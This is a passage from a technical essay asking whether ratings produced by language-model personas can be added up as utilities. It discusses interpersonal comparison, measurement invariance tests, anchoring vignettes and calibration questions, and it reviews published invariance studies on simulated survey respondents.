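
So far, the argument shows only how comparable η is. To draw conclusions about utility, the researcher must also assume that η is utility, that it is cardinal, and that equal loadings reflect a unit that is really the same for everyone.

For Blackorby and colleagues, utility measures how good a person's life is from their own point of view, and people's preferences can diverge from it because of altruism, irrationality or lack of information. The nurse may want the carbon tax mainly for her grandchildren's sake. If the sum already includes the grandchildren's own benefits, adding her wish counts those benefits twice. The mathematics doesn't require utility to represent well-being, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (in the 2002 chapter) allow for other indicators, such as a person's opportunities. A sum of latent intensities can therefore legitimately measure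 how strongly citizens want a policy, but calling it total welfare needs a separate argument.

Cardinality means that equal differences in η are equal differences in utility. The straight-line model treats equal steps in the ratings as equal steps in η, but utility might be an increasing, curved function f of η. If f is the same for all citizens, levels remain comparable, so maximin still works. The sum may not. Treating the three citizens' original ratings as their η, X's lead in the sum becomes

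[f(8) − f(5.5)] − [f(5) − f(4)]

because C's f(6) for X cancels A's f(6) for Y. Y would win if the step from 4 to 5 represented more utility than the whole stretch from 5.5 to 8. Good fit of the factor model wouldn't exclude this, since the model describes how answers depend on η and contains nothing about how utility depends on it.

The common unit is the most difficult of the three assumptions. The next section discusses whether passing the test for equal loadings establishes it.

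The derivation also treats each persona as a group, with policies as the observations. If the groups are demographic classes instead, the usual analysis fixes the scale of η separately for each policy. Equal loadings for Democrats and Republicans within each policy then aren't enough to compare a Democrat's gain from switching between two policies with a Republican's loss. The researcher would have to fit the policies together and test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across policies as well as across groups.

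### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

Robbins argued in the 1930s that we cannot find out whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can observe what people choose but not how much satisfaction they get, and we can introspect only on our own minds. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but he regarded them as value judgements that economics could not verify. His objection applies fully to ratings, because two citizens could give the same answer to every question while one of them wanted everything twice as much.

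The objection persists partly because choices alone never reveal a common unit of utility. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) quote the economist Gareth Myles, who wrote that people's preferences formally justify only the two non-comparable classes, and that assuming more takes "an increasing degree of pure faith".

John Harsanyi defended comparisons of utility between people in 1955. People routinely judge how satisfied someone else is by imagining having that person's tastes and circumstances. If two people behave alike in every relevant way that we can observe, he argued, we have no reason to suppose that they differ in how much satisfaction they feel. Such a judgement can be wrong, like any other inference from evidence.

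Harsanyi proved that a planner choosing for a group must rank risky prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities if the planner and each member evaluate prospects by expected utility and the planner respects unanimous preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights, which matter as much as the units because tripling one person's weight has the same effect as tripling that person's ratings. Blackorby and colleagues prove a version with equal weights by adding anonymity. But anonymity makes one person's 8 interchangeable with another's, so it is reasonable only for utilities that are already comparable. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding utilities but does not establish the common unit that the sum requires.

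Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that the smallest difference a person can notice might serve as a common unit of utility. For simulated personas, this unit would partly depend on the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature makes a persona's choices less consistent, so the difference between two outcomes must be larger before the persona reliably prefers the better one. The persona would then appear to have fewer units between its best and worst outcomes, even though its prompt had not changed.

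Researchers who use surveys of life satisfaction to advise governments face the same dispute. Cohen Kaminitz, in *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction*, distinguishes sceptical, pragmatic and ethical-normative approaches to it. A researcher could take an ethical approach to simulated citizens by deciding that one rating point counts the same whoever gives it, as an election counts every vote the same. That decision would need no invariance test, but it would give more influence to any persona whose prompt makes the model spread its ratings more widely. Counting votes equally would avoid that problem, so she would have to explain why she preferred rating points. The natural explanation is that points measure how much each citizen cares, which is again a claim about measurement.

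## Can ratings pass the tests and still have different units?

Yes. Equal loadings don't establish the common unit needed to add up ratings. If a persona prompt makes the language model exaggerate all of a citizen's answers by the same factor, the ratings still pass the test for metric invariance, but the citizen appears to want everything more strongly than she does.

### A stretch that leaves the loadings equal

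Suppose personas A and B want every outcome equally strongly, so that η is the same for both. A's answers follow the usual straight line, x = τ_i + λ_i·η + ε. B's prompt makes the language model spread the same answers out around the midpoint m by a factor k:

x_B = m + k·(x − m)

With m = 5 and k = 1.5, a 7 becomes an 8 and a 3 becomes a 2. Putting A's straight line into this formula gives

x_B = [k·τ_i + (1 − k)·m] + k·λ_i·η + k·ε

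B's loadings are therefore k times A's. A researcher who could observe η would notice that one more unit of wanting moves B's answers further than A's, but she has only the answers. When the software sets B's loadings equal to A's, it can rescale B's latent intensity to η* = k·η, because λ_i·η* = k·λ_i·η. The equal loadings then fit perfectly, and the stretch appears only as a latent variance that is k² times as large.

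With the carbon-tax loadings of 2, 1.5 and 1, and a variance of 1 for η, the covariances between A's answers are 3, 2 and 1.5. B's are 6.75, 4.5 and 3.375. Each is 2.25 times A's, and metric invariance requires such a common multiple. A persona who used the scale as A does, but actually wanted everything 1.5 times as strongly, would produce the same covariances as B.

The scalar test sometimes detects the stretch. To keep B's intercepts equal to A's as well, the software can add a constant c to B's latent intensity. That constant has to account for the change in every intercept:

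λ_i·c = [k·τ_i + (1 − k)·m] − τ_i = (1 − k)(m − τ_i)

c = (1 − k)(m − τ_i) / λ_i

B has only one c, so scalar invariance holds only if the right-hand side is the same for every item. The table shows this calculation for two items with loadings of 1, again with k = 1.5 and m = 5.

| A's intercepts | B's intercepts | c required by each item | Scalar invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | Holds |
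| 4 and 4 | 3.5 and 3.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 | Holds, but B's average intensity seems 0.5 lower if η averages zero |
| 5 and 4 | 5 and 3.5 | 0 and −0.5 | Fails |

The quantity (m − τ_i)/λ_i is the latent intensity at which the expected answer to question i equals the midpoint. The scalar test therefore does not detect the stretch when all the questions reach the midpoint at the same intensity. Good questionnaire design makes this likely. The illustrative protocol told its 40 personas to use 5 for indifference on all four questions, so a stretch around 5 passes the test if they follow that instruction.

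A researcher can also misread a failed test. The three carbon-tax questions had intercepts of 5, 5 and 3, so the third reaches the midpoint only at η = 2. The stretch lowers its intercept from 3 to 2 and leaves the other two at 5. A researcher would probably attribute the failure to the third question, give it a separate intercept for B, and keep using ratings that are still stretched.

If the prompt exaggerates B's whole answer, including the noise, B's residual variances are 2.25 times A's, and the strict invariance test can detect the difference. But the language model might instead produce a more extreme typical answer for B, with the same scatter around it as for A. The residual variances are then equal, and B's ratings can pass all four levels. Failing the strict test wouldn't show that the units differ either, since B's answers might just be noisier.

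If a stretched persona and a more passionate one produce the same distribution of answers, no statistic calculated from those answers can separate them, however much data is collected. Invariance tests can detect distortions that affect some items more than others, but they miss any distortion equivalent to a change in η. A constant shift is equivalent to such a change if it moves each answer in proportion to its loading.

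### What a common unit requires

Researchers who use happiness surveys have a similar problem, since two people who both answer 7 out of 10 may not be equally happy. The philosopher Michael Plant breaks the assumption that such answers are comparable into four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2020):

1. The state itself comes in intensities, so that differences between them have sizes.
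2. Every one-point step on the scale represents the same difference in intensity.
3. A person's scale keeps its meaning over time.
4. Different people's scales have the same meaning at a given time.

Plant also distinguishes two strengths of comparability. "Minimal cardinality", which corresponds to unit comparability, requires a one-point change to be the same size for everyone. "Maximal cardinality", which corresponds to full comparability, also requires each number to stand for the same level for everyone. Persona B violates the fourth condition even in its minimal form.

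For people, support for the first condition comes largely from introspection. Most of us would say that a broken leg hurts far more than a stubbed toe, not just more. We can't introspect for a persona, but the condition could still have a behavioural meaning. A persona might consistently give up more for one outcome than for another.

The second condition means much the same for a persona as for a person, and a researcher can test it wherever the true quantity is known. Andrew Oswald found in 2008 that people's ratings of their own height rise roughly in a straight line with their measured height. A researcher could write heights into persona prompts and ask the personas to rate how tall they are, although a linear result for height wouldn't guarantee one for ratings of policies.

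Even small non-linearities in how raters use a scale may matter for a target utility. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found in experiments that people's use of well-being scales is only mildly non-linear, then tested how this affects more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 economics papers. The signs of the estimates were highly robust, but their relative sizes were not. A sum of ratings depends on relative sizes because it weighs one citizen's gain against another's loss.

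A persona doesn't live through extreme experiences that could change what it means by a 10, so the third condition applies instead to new runs, new wordings and new versions of the language model. The low test-retest reliability that Bang and colleagues found on Qwen comes mostly from noise, which averages out over enough answers. An updated language model could change the scale permanently, so ratings from before and after the update shouldn't be added together without checking that the scale is the same.

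Survey researchers often set the fourth condition aside because they expect differences in scale use to be random and to cancel out in large samples. That assumption is harder to make for personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the attributes of real participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. In the synthetic answers, the attributes accounted for variance equal to 62% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the total variance in people's answers. In people's own answers, they accounted for 19%. The models answered as if they were applying a simple rule to a few cues in the profile. If scale use follows the same cues, it will differ systematically between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. This remains a suspicion, because the study measured opinions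 and not scale use.

### Would personas agree on what 0 and 10 mean?

Plant nevertheless thinks that people's answers are probably comparable. A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't specify how happy a 10 is, but respondents want the researcher to understand them, as speakers usually do, so each tries to use the scale as others would. They can't confer, so they look for what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone. When Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, the most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon. Plant suggests that the focal point for a happiness scale is to use 0 and 10 for the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice, with equal steps between them. If everyone does this, the answers are comparable.

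Two facts make a shared interpretation of the scale more likely. One language model writes all the simulated citizens' answers, so it doesn't have to predict how other respondents will use the scale. It has also learned from a great deal of human text how people normally use such scales.

But Plant's argument assumes that respondents want the researcher to understand them. In a persona prompt, the researcher asks the model to imitate someone, and a faithful imitation would include that person's habits with numbers, such as any tendency to exaggerate.

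The focal endpoints would also be less clear. Most people have some idea of the happiest and unhappiest moments in a life, but few have thought about how strongly anyone could want a carbon tax. A persona might use 10 for whatever it wants most. A citizen with mild preferences would then spread her ratings as widely as a passionate one, and summing the ratings would give both citizens equal weight. A researcher could reduce the ambiguity by defining 10 as wanting an outcome as strongly as anyone in the country wants any policy, but she would still have to check that the personas applied the definition in the same way.

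### Anchoring vignettes

To measure k, the researcher needs all the personas to rate something whose true level she can treat as the same for all of them. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed anchoring vignettes for this purpose, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people. They quote Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which has the highest life expectancy in India and also by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. The answers alone would suggest that Kerala is unhealthy, and only outside information such as life expectancy corrects that impression.

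In King and colleagues' main example, respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. They then rate the say of several people, usually five to seven, described in vignettes. Alison lacks clean drinking water but supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with it and looks likely to win. Moses also lacks clean water, but he can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Alison's situation is the same whoever reads about it, so if two respondents rate her differently, they probably use the answer categories differently.

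The method requires two assumptions:

- **Response consistency:** each respondent uses the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes.
- **Vignette equivalence:** all respondents perceive the level described in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

Suppose the researcher writes two vignettes about the carbon tax. Dana would pay $40 a month to get it and has written to her senator twice. Lee would prefer not to have it but wouldn't pay anything to stop it. Averaged over repeated answers, A rates Dana's desire for the tax at 7 and Lee's at 4, while B rates them at 8 and 3.5. If both assumptions hold,

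k = (8 − 3.5) / (7 − 4) = 1.5

The vignettes also give the shift, since B's ratings equal 1.5 times A's, minus 2.5. To convert B's ratings to A's scale, the researcher adds 2.5 and then divides by 1.5. If she already knew that B stretches answers around 5, she would need only the two ratings of Dana, since (8 − 5)/(7 − 5) is also 1.5.

The correction can change which policy wins:

| | Carbon tax | Fuel subsidy |
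|---|---|---|
| A's rating | 2 | 8 |
| B's rating | 9.5 | 2 |
| Sum | 11.5 | 10 |
| B's rating on A's scale | 8 | 3 |
| Corrected sum | 10 | 11 |

Estimating k takes more than a few answers. If B's answers scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, one answer to each vignette gives k a standard error of about 0.24, even if the researcher knows A's averages exactly. With 25 answers to each, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Repeated answers are easy to collect because personas don't get tired, but correcting for an oddity in how one vignette is worded requires more vignettes rather than more answers.

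### Calibration questions

Vignettes leave a lot to the reader's imagination, so *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader set of calibration questions. Each calibration question should have the same true answer for every respondent. Some are vignettes, and others ask how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on a map of a fictional continent. In the study, 3,358 American online workers answered 18 such questions on a slider from 0 to 100.

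The working paper describes each person's scale use by a shift and a stretch, as with persona B, but relative to the average respondent:

person's rating = shift + stretch × (average respondent's rating of the same thing)

Regressing one person's 18 answers on the sample's average answers gives an intercept and a slope, which is the person's stretch. The straight line fitted well. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so a person at the upper end uses four times as many points for the same difference as a person at the lower end. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question, and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch persisted when people answered again about seven weeks later.

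Correcting for scale use also strengthened the relationship between people's height in physical units and their 0-to-100 rating of it, which is good evidence that the method measures something real. In The Unjournal's evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two reviewers highly praised the work, which is still an interim version.

Benjamin and colleagues show that ignoring the stretches biases an average rating by the covariance between people's stretches and their ratings on the common scale. The same reasoning applies to the gap between each citizen's ratings of two policies:

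average reported gap − average true gap = Cov(stretch, true gap)

Stretches cancel out in a large enough sample unless they are related to what citizens want. Suppose half of the personas are Democrats who prefer the carbon tax to the fuel subsidy by 2.5 points on the common scale, and half are Republicans who prefer the subsidy by 2 points. The tax should win by an average of 0.25 points. But if the stretch is 0.6 for Democrats and 1.4 for Republicans, Democrats report preferring the tax by 1.5 points and Republicans report preferring the subsidy by 2.8, so the subsidy wins by an average of 0.65.

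Both stretches are within the range found in people. Among people, though, demographics explained only 14% of the variance in the stretch, which limits how strongly it can be related to group membership. Personas' answers depend much more on their profiles, so it is more plausible that their stretch is strongly related to party.

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individual people's answers, and instead correct averages, variances and covariances for the whole sample. Correcting an individual's answers means dividing by an estimated stretch, which may be close to zero when the estimate is noisy. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error was 0.27. A researcher with personas could ask hundreds of calibration questions, so correcting each persona is more realistic.

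Questions about circles and lines leave little room for interpretation, but they capture only the rating habits that a respondent applies to every scale. A persona prompt might make the language model exaggerate political answers without changing how it rates a grey circle. The calibration would then give a stretch of 1, and the political ratings would stay uncorrected. Vignettes about people who want policies are closer to the ratings that need correcting, so they are the better choice for a target utility if their two assumptions hold.

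### Do all personas perceive a vignette alike?

People disagree about vignettes. Angelini and colleagues asked Europeans to rate the life satisfaction of John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and regular visits from his grandchildren. About 30% of Germans called him satisfied or very satisfied, and another 30% called him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These respondents probably agree on what "satisfied" means and disagree about John's life. Treating their disagreement as a difference in scale use would produce a false correction.

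The design of vignettes affects whether people rate them in the intended order. The Happier Lives Institute ran a pilot survey with 128 British participants. Half of them rated three vignettes from an earlier study, and 78% of that group put them in the intended order. The other half rated new vignettes that said more about the person's state of mind, and everyone in that group put them in the intended order. A vignette for simulated citizens should likewise describe how much Dana wants the tax and include few demographic details from which the language model could guess her view.

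Personas might satisfy vignette equivalence better than people do, because the same model reads every vignette with the same background knowledge. But the persona prompt is also in the context, and it may change how the model interprets a vignette. A Republican persona may consider paying $40 a month for a carbon tax a sign of fanaticism, while a Democratic persona considers it ordinary commitment. If so, the estimate of k includes their disagreement about Dana.

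*Slipping anchor?* proposes a partial test that checks whether the perceived difference between two vignettes varies with respondents' characteristics. If personas may also stretch the scale, the researcher has to compare ratios of differences, which requires at least three vignettes. Suppose persona A rates three vignettes 8, 6 and 3, so the differences are 2 and 3. Stretching the scale by a factor of 1.5 around 5 turns these ratings into 9.5, 6.5 and 2. The differences become 3 and 4.5, and their ratio is still two to three. If persona B instead answers 9.5, 8 and 2, the ratio is one to four, so either B perceives the vignettes differently or the two personas' scales aren't linearly related.

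This test has the same limitation as the invariance tests. If B perceives the people in all the vignettes as further apart by a common factor, the ratios don't change. For this reason, the Happier Lives Institute calls the equivalence assumption untestable in its full form. It adds that for comparing groups, it is enough to assume that differences in perception are unrelated to the characteristics under study. Vignettes therefore still require an assumption about how personas read a short text that the researcher wrote, but this is easier to defend than an assumption about how strongly they want a policy.

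### Does a persona keep its scale when it rates someone else?

Response consistency is the more doubtful assumption for personas. A vignette looks much like a persona prompt, since both briefly describe a person and then ask what that person wants. When the language model reads about Dana, it may stop answering as the nurse from Ohio and give the rating that Dana herself or a neutral narrator would give. In either case, A and B would both rate Dana 7 and Lee 4, and the researcher would estimate k as 1 and leave B's carbon tax rating of 9.5 uncorrected. Identical vignette ratings could mean that the personas share a scale or that the model stops answering as the persona when it rates other people.

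Benjamin and colleagues describe a test that the economist Angus Deaton suggested for human respondents, which checks whether people rate their own well-being the same as that of a vignette character whose situation is exactly like theirs. Nobody can write down a real person's whole situation, but a persona's profile is already a short text that the researcher can turn into a vignette. For example, the researcher can describe "Carol, a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio" and ask the nurse persona to rate Carol. If the persona rates its own desire for the tax at 9.5 and Carol's at 8, response consistency is in doubt. If it gives 9.5 both times, the result is less informative, because the model may have answered as Carol and exaggerated her rating too.

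With personas, the researcher can also introduce a stretch and measure its size. She copies the nurse's profile and adds a sentence telling the copy to answer further from the middle of the scale. The two versions should have the same preferences, so comparing the spread of their own ratings gives the true k. Both then rate Dana, Lee and the other vignettes. If the vignettes give the same k, the model also applies the stretch when rating other people. If they give a k of 1, it doesn't, and vignettes can't correct ratings from this model. A success would be weaker evidence than a failure, because the model might apply an explicit instruction everywhere but exaggerate in response to the label "Republican" only when the persona talks about itself.

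There seems to be no published study that uses anchoring vignettes or calibration questions to compare how personas use a scale, although one may well exist. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) has "calibration" in its subtitle, but it addresses a different problem, and the word there seems to mean agreement with people. The study builds each persona from a real person's word-for-word answers to one questionnaire and has the model fill in another. If that person mostly chose the extremes of the scale, the persona prompt includes those answers, and the model may copy the habit along with the person's opinions.

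*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) examines a method in which the persona answers in its own words instead of choosing a number. A separate procedure then compares the answer with a written statement for each point on the scale, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Scale statements about behaviour in everyday language worked substantially better than formal survey terms. Every persona's text goes through the same conversion, which removes differences in how personas turn a judgement into a number. But the conversion doesn't remove exaggeration from the text itself. If a prompt makes the nurse write "I'd be furious if Congress rejected this" while the student, who wants the tax just as much, writes "I'd be disappointed", the conversion carries the nurse's exaggeration into the rating.

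## What have invariance tests on simulated respondents found?

Researchers have run these tests on simulated respondents only a few times, mostly with questionnaires about personality, skills or feelings. In the most detailed study, simulated men and women passed the metric test on three of four questionnaires and the scalar test on two. Invariance has held less well between simulated and real people. There seems to be no published test that compares political personas or uses ratings of policies, so the evidence bears on a target utility only indirectly.

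### Simulated men and women

Cipriani and colleagues wanted to know whether psychologists could try out a questionnaire on a language model before paying people to answer it. In each of four studies, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, impersonate about 300 British respondents. The prompt gave the respondent's age and gender (and ethnicity, except in Study 2), followed by the whole questionnaire. Each simulated respondent answered three differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the three answers to each item. They then split the respondents into men and women and fitted the four invariance models.

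They accepted a level of invariance if the CFI fell by at most .010 and the RMSEA rose by at most .015, which are the usual cutoffs. The table gives the CFI at each level.

| Study | Subject of the questionnaire | Items | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticing the effects of climate change | 15 | .827 | about .82 | .640 | .554 |
| 2 | Confidence with digital technology | 25 | .954 | .953 | .932 | .931 |
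| 3 | Shame and guilt about using AI | 9 | .993 | .995 | .994 | .996 |
| 4 | Anxiety about AI | 13 | .972 | .970 | .967 | .965 |

By that rule, full invariance holds between simulated men and women in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 2, metric invariance holds, but the CFI falls by .021 at the scalar step, twice the limit. In Study 1, the factor model doesn't fit. Cipriani and colleagues call its CFI of .827 acceptable, although they had rejected the same factor structure, with the same CFI, for the simulated sample as a whole.

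Their abstract nevertheless reports "full internal measurement invariance across gender", but in the body of the paper they list Study 1 as partial support and describe the evidence for scalar invariance in Study 2 as limited. They still count Study 2 as a success.

The CFI also understates the misfit in Study 2. Setting the intercepts equal raised χ² by about 273 for 19 constraints in Study 2, and by about 219 for 11 constraints in Study 1. After subtracting the increase expected by chance, that is roughly 13 points per constraint in Study 2 and 19 in Study 1. These amounts are fairly similar, yet the CFI fell by .021 in Study 2 and by about .18 in Study 1.

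The difference comes from the baseline model used to calculate the CFI. The published figures imply that this model's excess misfit was about 12,900 in Study 2 and 1,200 in Study 1. It was larger in Study 2 because that study had more items and they were more strongly correlated. The same amount of extra misfit therefore lowers the CFI only about a tenth as much in Study 2 as in Study 1.

A real difference in confidence between men and women can't explain the failure in Study 2. The scalar step added 19 degrees of freedom for 25 items and six factors, which means the six latent means were free to differ. Simulated women must therefore have rated some items higher or lower than their other answers predict.

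The loadings look better, because setting them equal lowered the CFI by no more than about .01 in any study. Equal loadings, or metric invariance, are what a utilitarian sum requires. But the chi-square difference test would probably reject them in Study 2, where χ² rose by 37 for 19 constraints. If the loadings were equal, chance would produce an increase above 30 only one time in twenty. This comparison is approximate because the study used a robust estimator, for which such differences need a correction. The tests also would not have detected a prompt that stretched all of a group's answers by the same factor.

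### How much do the passes count for?

The passes in Studies 3 and 4 are less impressive than they look, partly because Cipriani and colleagues built those two questionnaires from simulated answers. Experts screened the draft items, GPT-4o-mini answered the remaining ones, and the researchers used a factor analysis of its answers to choose and group the final items. They then tested invariance between men and women in the same simulated data, after removing items that didn't fit GPT-4o-mini's pattern of answers. This selection mainly makes the configural model more likely to fit, and it doesn't guarantee that men and women have equal loadings or intercepts.

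It's also possible that gender hardly affected the answers. In Study 3, even the strict model's misfit is about what chance alone would produce (χ² = 75.3, df = 69). We would expect this result if the words "man" and "woman" made no difference, so that the two groups were in effect random halves of one sample.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field at a time in the profiles of their simulated Lithuanian employees and had the model fill in the questionnaire again. Changing the person's role (manager or not) moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, changing education moved them by 0.33, and changing gender moved them by only 0.06. If a model gives almost the same answers for two groups, they will usually pass an invariance test, but that is little reason to expect Democrats and Republicans to pass, because models answer very differently for them.

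GPT-4o-mini did respond to gender on some subjects, as the unequal intercepts in Studies 1 and 2 show. The worst result came from the climate change questionnaire, which is the closest of the four to a policy question. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that disinformation about this politicised subject may have contaminated the training data. They also note that this questionnaire has a five-point scale, while the others have six or seven points, and that its developers derived its factors differently. Results from one questionnaire are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

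None of the four questionnaires measures how strongly a respondent wants an outcome. Full invariance in Study 4 would let a researcher compare the average AI anxiety of simulated men and women. Adding up gains and losses from policies would also require equal loadings across policies and between individual personas, which these comparisons can't test.

### A DIF study of depression questions

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, tested each item for DIF. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered the CES-D, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, as personas with different demographics. The study used the generalized partial credit model, which is related to the graded response model and describes the choice between neighbouring answer categories.

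It found DIF between simulated men and women, but the pattern differed from the one in human data. An item that is fair to real men and women may therefore be unfair to simulated ones, or the reverse, so researchers can't rely on lists of biased items from human surveys when they use personas.

The study's further analyses suggest that the bias in individual items may come more from sampling variance than from wording. If so, repeating the test on newly generated answers should flag different items. This check is easy to run with personas, and it is needed because testing each of the CES-D's 20 items at the 5% level would flag about one per model by chance. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how far the DIF would shift a persona's total score.

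The method is the useful part for intensity ratings. A researcher who asks several questions about each policy could run the same analysis on simulated Democrats and Republicans, as long as the two groups overlap in how much they want the policy.

### Simulated and real respondents

To combine simulated and human ratings, or to check simulated totals against a survey, a researcher also needs the personas to use the scale as people do. Summing ratings across personas doesn't require this.

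Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at the comparison in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as 100 personas, each described in a few short statements such as "I practice yoga daily". They did not go on to a multi-group test because no factor model fitted the answers from any of the three language models well enough.

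With one factor per trait, GPT-4 had an average CFI of .78 when each prompt included its earlier answers. People scored only .79, so this measure doesn't distinguish GPT-4 from people. But when the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the human CFI rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .55.

The usual reliability coefficients did not reveal this. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items in a scale correlate strongly, was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, even though Llama 2 had a one-factor CFI of .49. All three models are now obsolete, and 100 personas are few for 60 items, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that consistent answers don't establish the intended factor structure.

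Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reached a similar conclusion with 37 more recent models. They used Tucker's coefficient of congruence, which measures how similar two patterns of loadings are. When most loadings are positive, two unrelated patterns can look alike, so they also calculated the coefficient after shuffling the items. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models matched the human pattern no better than shuffled items would.

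Cipriani and colleagues did run the full sequence of tests between people and personas. The CFI fell as follows:

| Study | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 |
| 2 | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 |
| 3 | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 |
| 4 | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 |

Only Study 4 reaches scalar invariance under the .010 rule. Study 3 misses the cutoff by .001, and Cipriani and colleagues count it as a pass, which is reasonable because the cutoff is a rule of thumb. In Study 2 the loadings already differ too much, and in Study 1 the configural model fits poorly. The two best results again come from the questionnaires built on simulated answers. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers may reflect a more standard interpretation of the items than those of any particular sample of people, so a structure derived from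 them also fits people's answers well.

Strict invariance fails in all four studies. Averaging alone could cause such a failure, because each simulated answer is the mean of three responses, while each person answered once. If a single simulated response had the same residual variance as a human answer, and the three residuals were independent, the averaged answer would have a third of that variance. But averaging can't fully explain the results, because Cipriani and colleagues report that in Study 4 residual variability was higher in the simulated answers than in the human ones.

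Even under full invariance, a persona can have a different latent level from its human counterpart, so invariance wouldn't show that the two answer alike. In Study 2, each simulated respondent had the same age and gender as a real one, but the intraclass correlation between their scores was only .19.

### Does a richer persona prompt help?

A prompt with only age and gender contains little information about a person, so a fuller one might bring the simulated and human groups closer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this with digital twins, which are personas whose prompts contain a real person's data. The data came from 2,058 people in the US who had answered hundreds of questions. Four models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire under seven kinds of prompt, ranging from demographics alone to demographics plus psychological measures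 and the results of decision-making experiments.

Zhang and Ma used a network method instead of factor analysis. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items if they remain correlated after controlling for all the others. Configural invariance means the items form the same clusters in both groups. An item's network loading is the total strength of its lines within its cluster, and metric invariance means these loadings are equal in both groups. They repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two groups to judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce.

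Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, reproduced the five expected clusters under all seven prompts, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so under only one. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, compared with about two in 44 expected by chance, and the twins' loadings were often stronger.

The richer prompts did improve prediction. For Gemma, the average per-item correlation between the twins' answers and the people's rose from .13 with demographics alone to .49 with the full prompt. Metric invariance still failed. A model can therefore become much better at predicting people's answers without its answers having the same structure as theirs.

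The difference was milder in a second dataset, with 702 people and a 60-item questionnaire, where fewer than half of the items had different loadings. But the people's own answers didn't form five clean clusters, and Zhang and Ma had to remove items before they could compare the groups.

These failures don't translate directly into the levels of factor analysis, because a network loading comes from correlations and so depends on noise. In the factor model, the correlation between an item and η is

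λ√ψ / √(λ²ψ + θ)

If λ and ψ are both 1, the correlation is .71 when the residual variance is 1 and .89 when it is 0.25. Twins that answer less noisily than people can therefore have stronger network loadings even if λ is the same for both.

The network method can also miss a difference that the factor test would detect. Suppose a prompt makes the model double the spread of its answers to one item, including the noise. That item's λ doubles, so metric invariance fails, but no correlation changes. The ordinary factor test is the better choice for someone who wants to add up ratings.

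Zhang and Ma deliberately didn't test for scalar or strict invariance. Twins' answers vary less than people's, and Zhang and Ma argue that this compression would make the intercepts and residual variances unequal without any meaningful difference in measurement. Omitting these tests may be fair when studying the structure of personality, but anyone who sums ratings needs to know about compression, because a compressed persona has less influence on the total. Compressed ratings can also pass a scalar invariance test, for the same reason that ratings stretched around the midpoint can.

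Comparing more and less detailed prompts for the same model is most relevant to simulated citizens, because both groups then consist of personas. On the 44-item questionnaire, the five clusters generally appeared under every prompt for all four models except gpt-oss-120b. On the 60-item questionnaire, the clusters mixed items from different traits. Loadings differed less between prompts with similar amounts of information, and most of the differences involved the least detailed prompts, such as demographics alone.

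The amount of detail in a persona prompt can thus change how the answers correlate with one another, even with the same model and the same people behind the personas. If a researcher has long interviews for some citizens and only a line of census data for the rest, and gives the model all of it, she may be adding up ratings from two groups with different loadings. Giving the model the same fields for every citizen would avoid this problem but discard information about some of them.

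### Is the test too strict?

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to this line of work, calling factor analysis of persona data "both trivial and irrelevant" as an indicator of what a model can do, because even human data often fail to reach adequate fit and invariance across populations. It proposes instead tracking whether simulated personalities move closer to human ones as conditions change.

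The objection is a good one against using invariance to rank language models, because a model that narrowly fails may still be much better than its predecessor, and a pass-or-fail test would hide that progress. But a researcher who adds up ratings needs the units to match. If they don't match in human surveys either, sums of human ratings are doubtful too.

### Political, national and value personas

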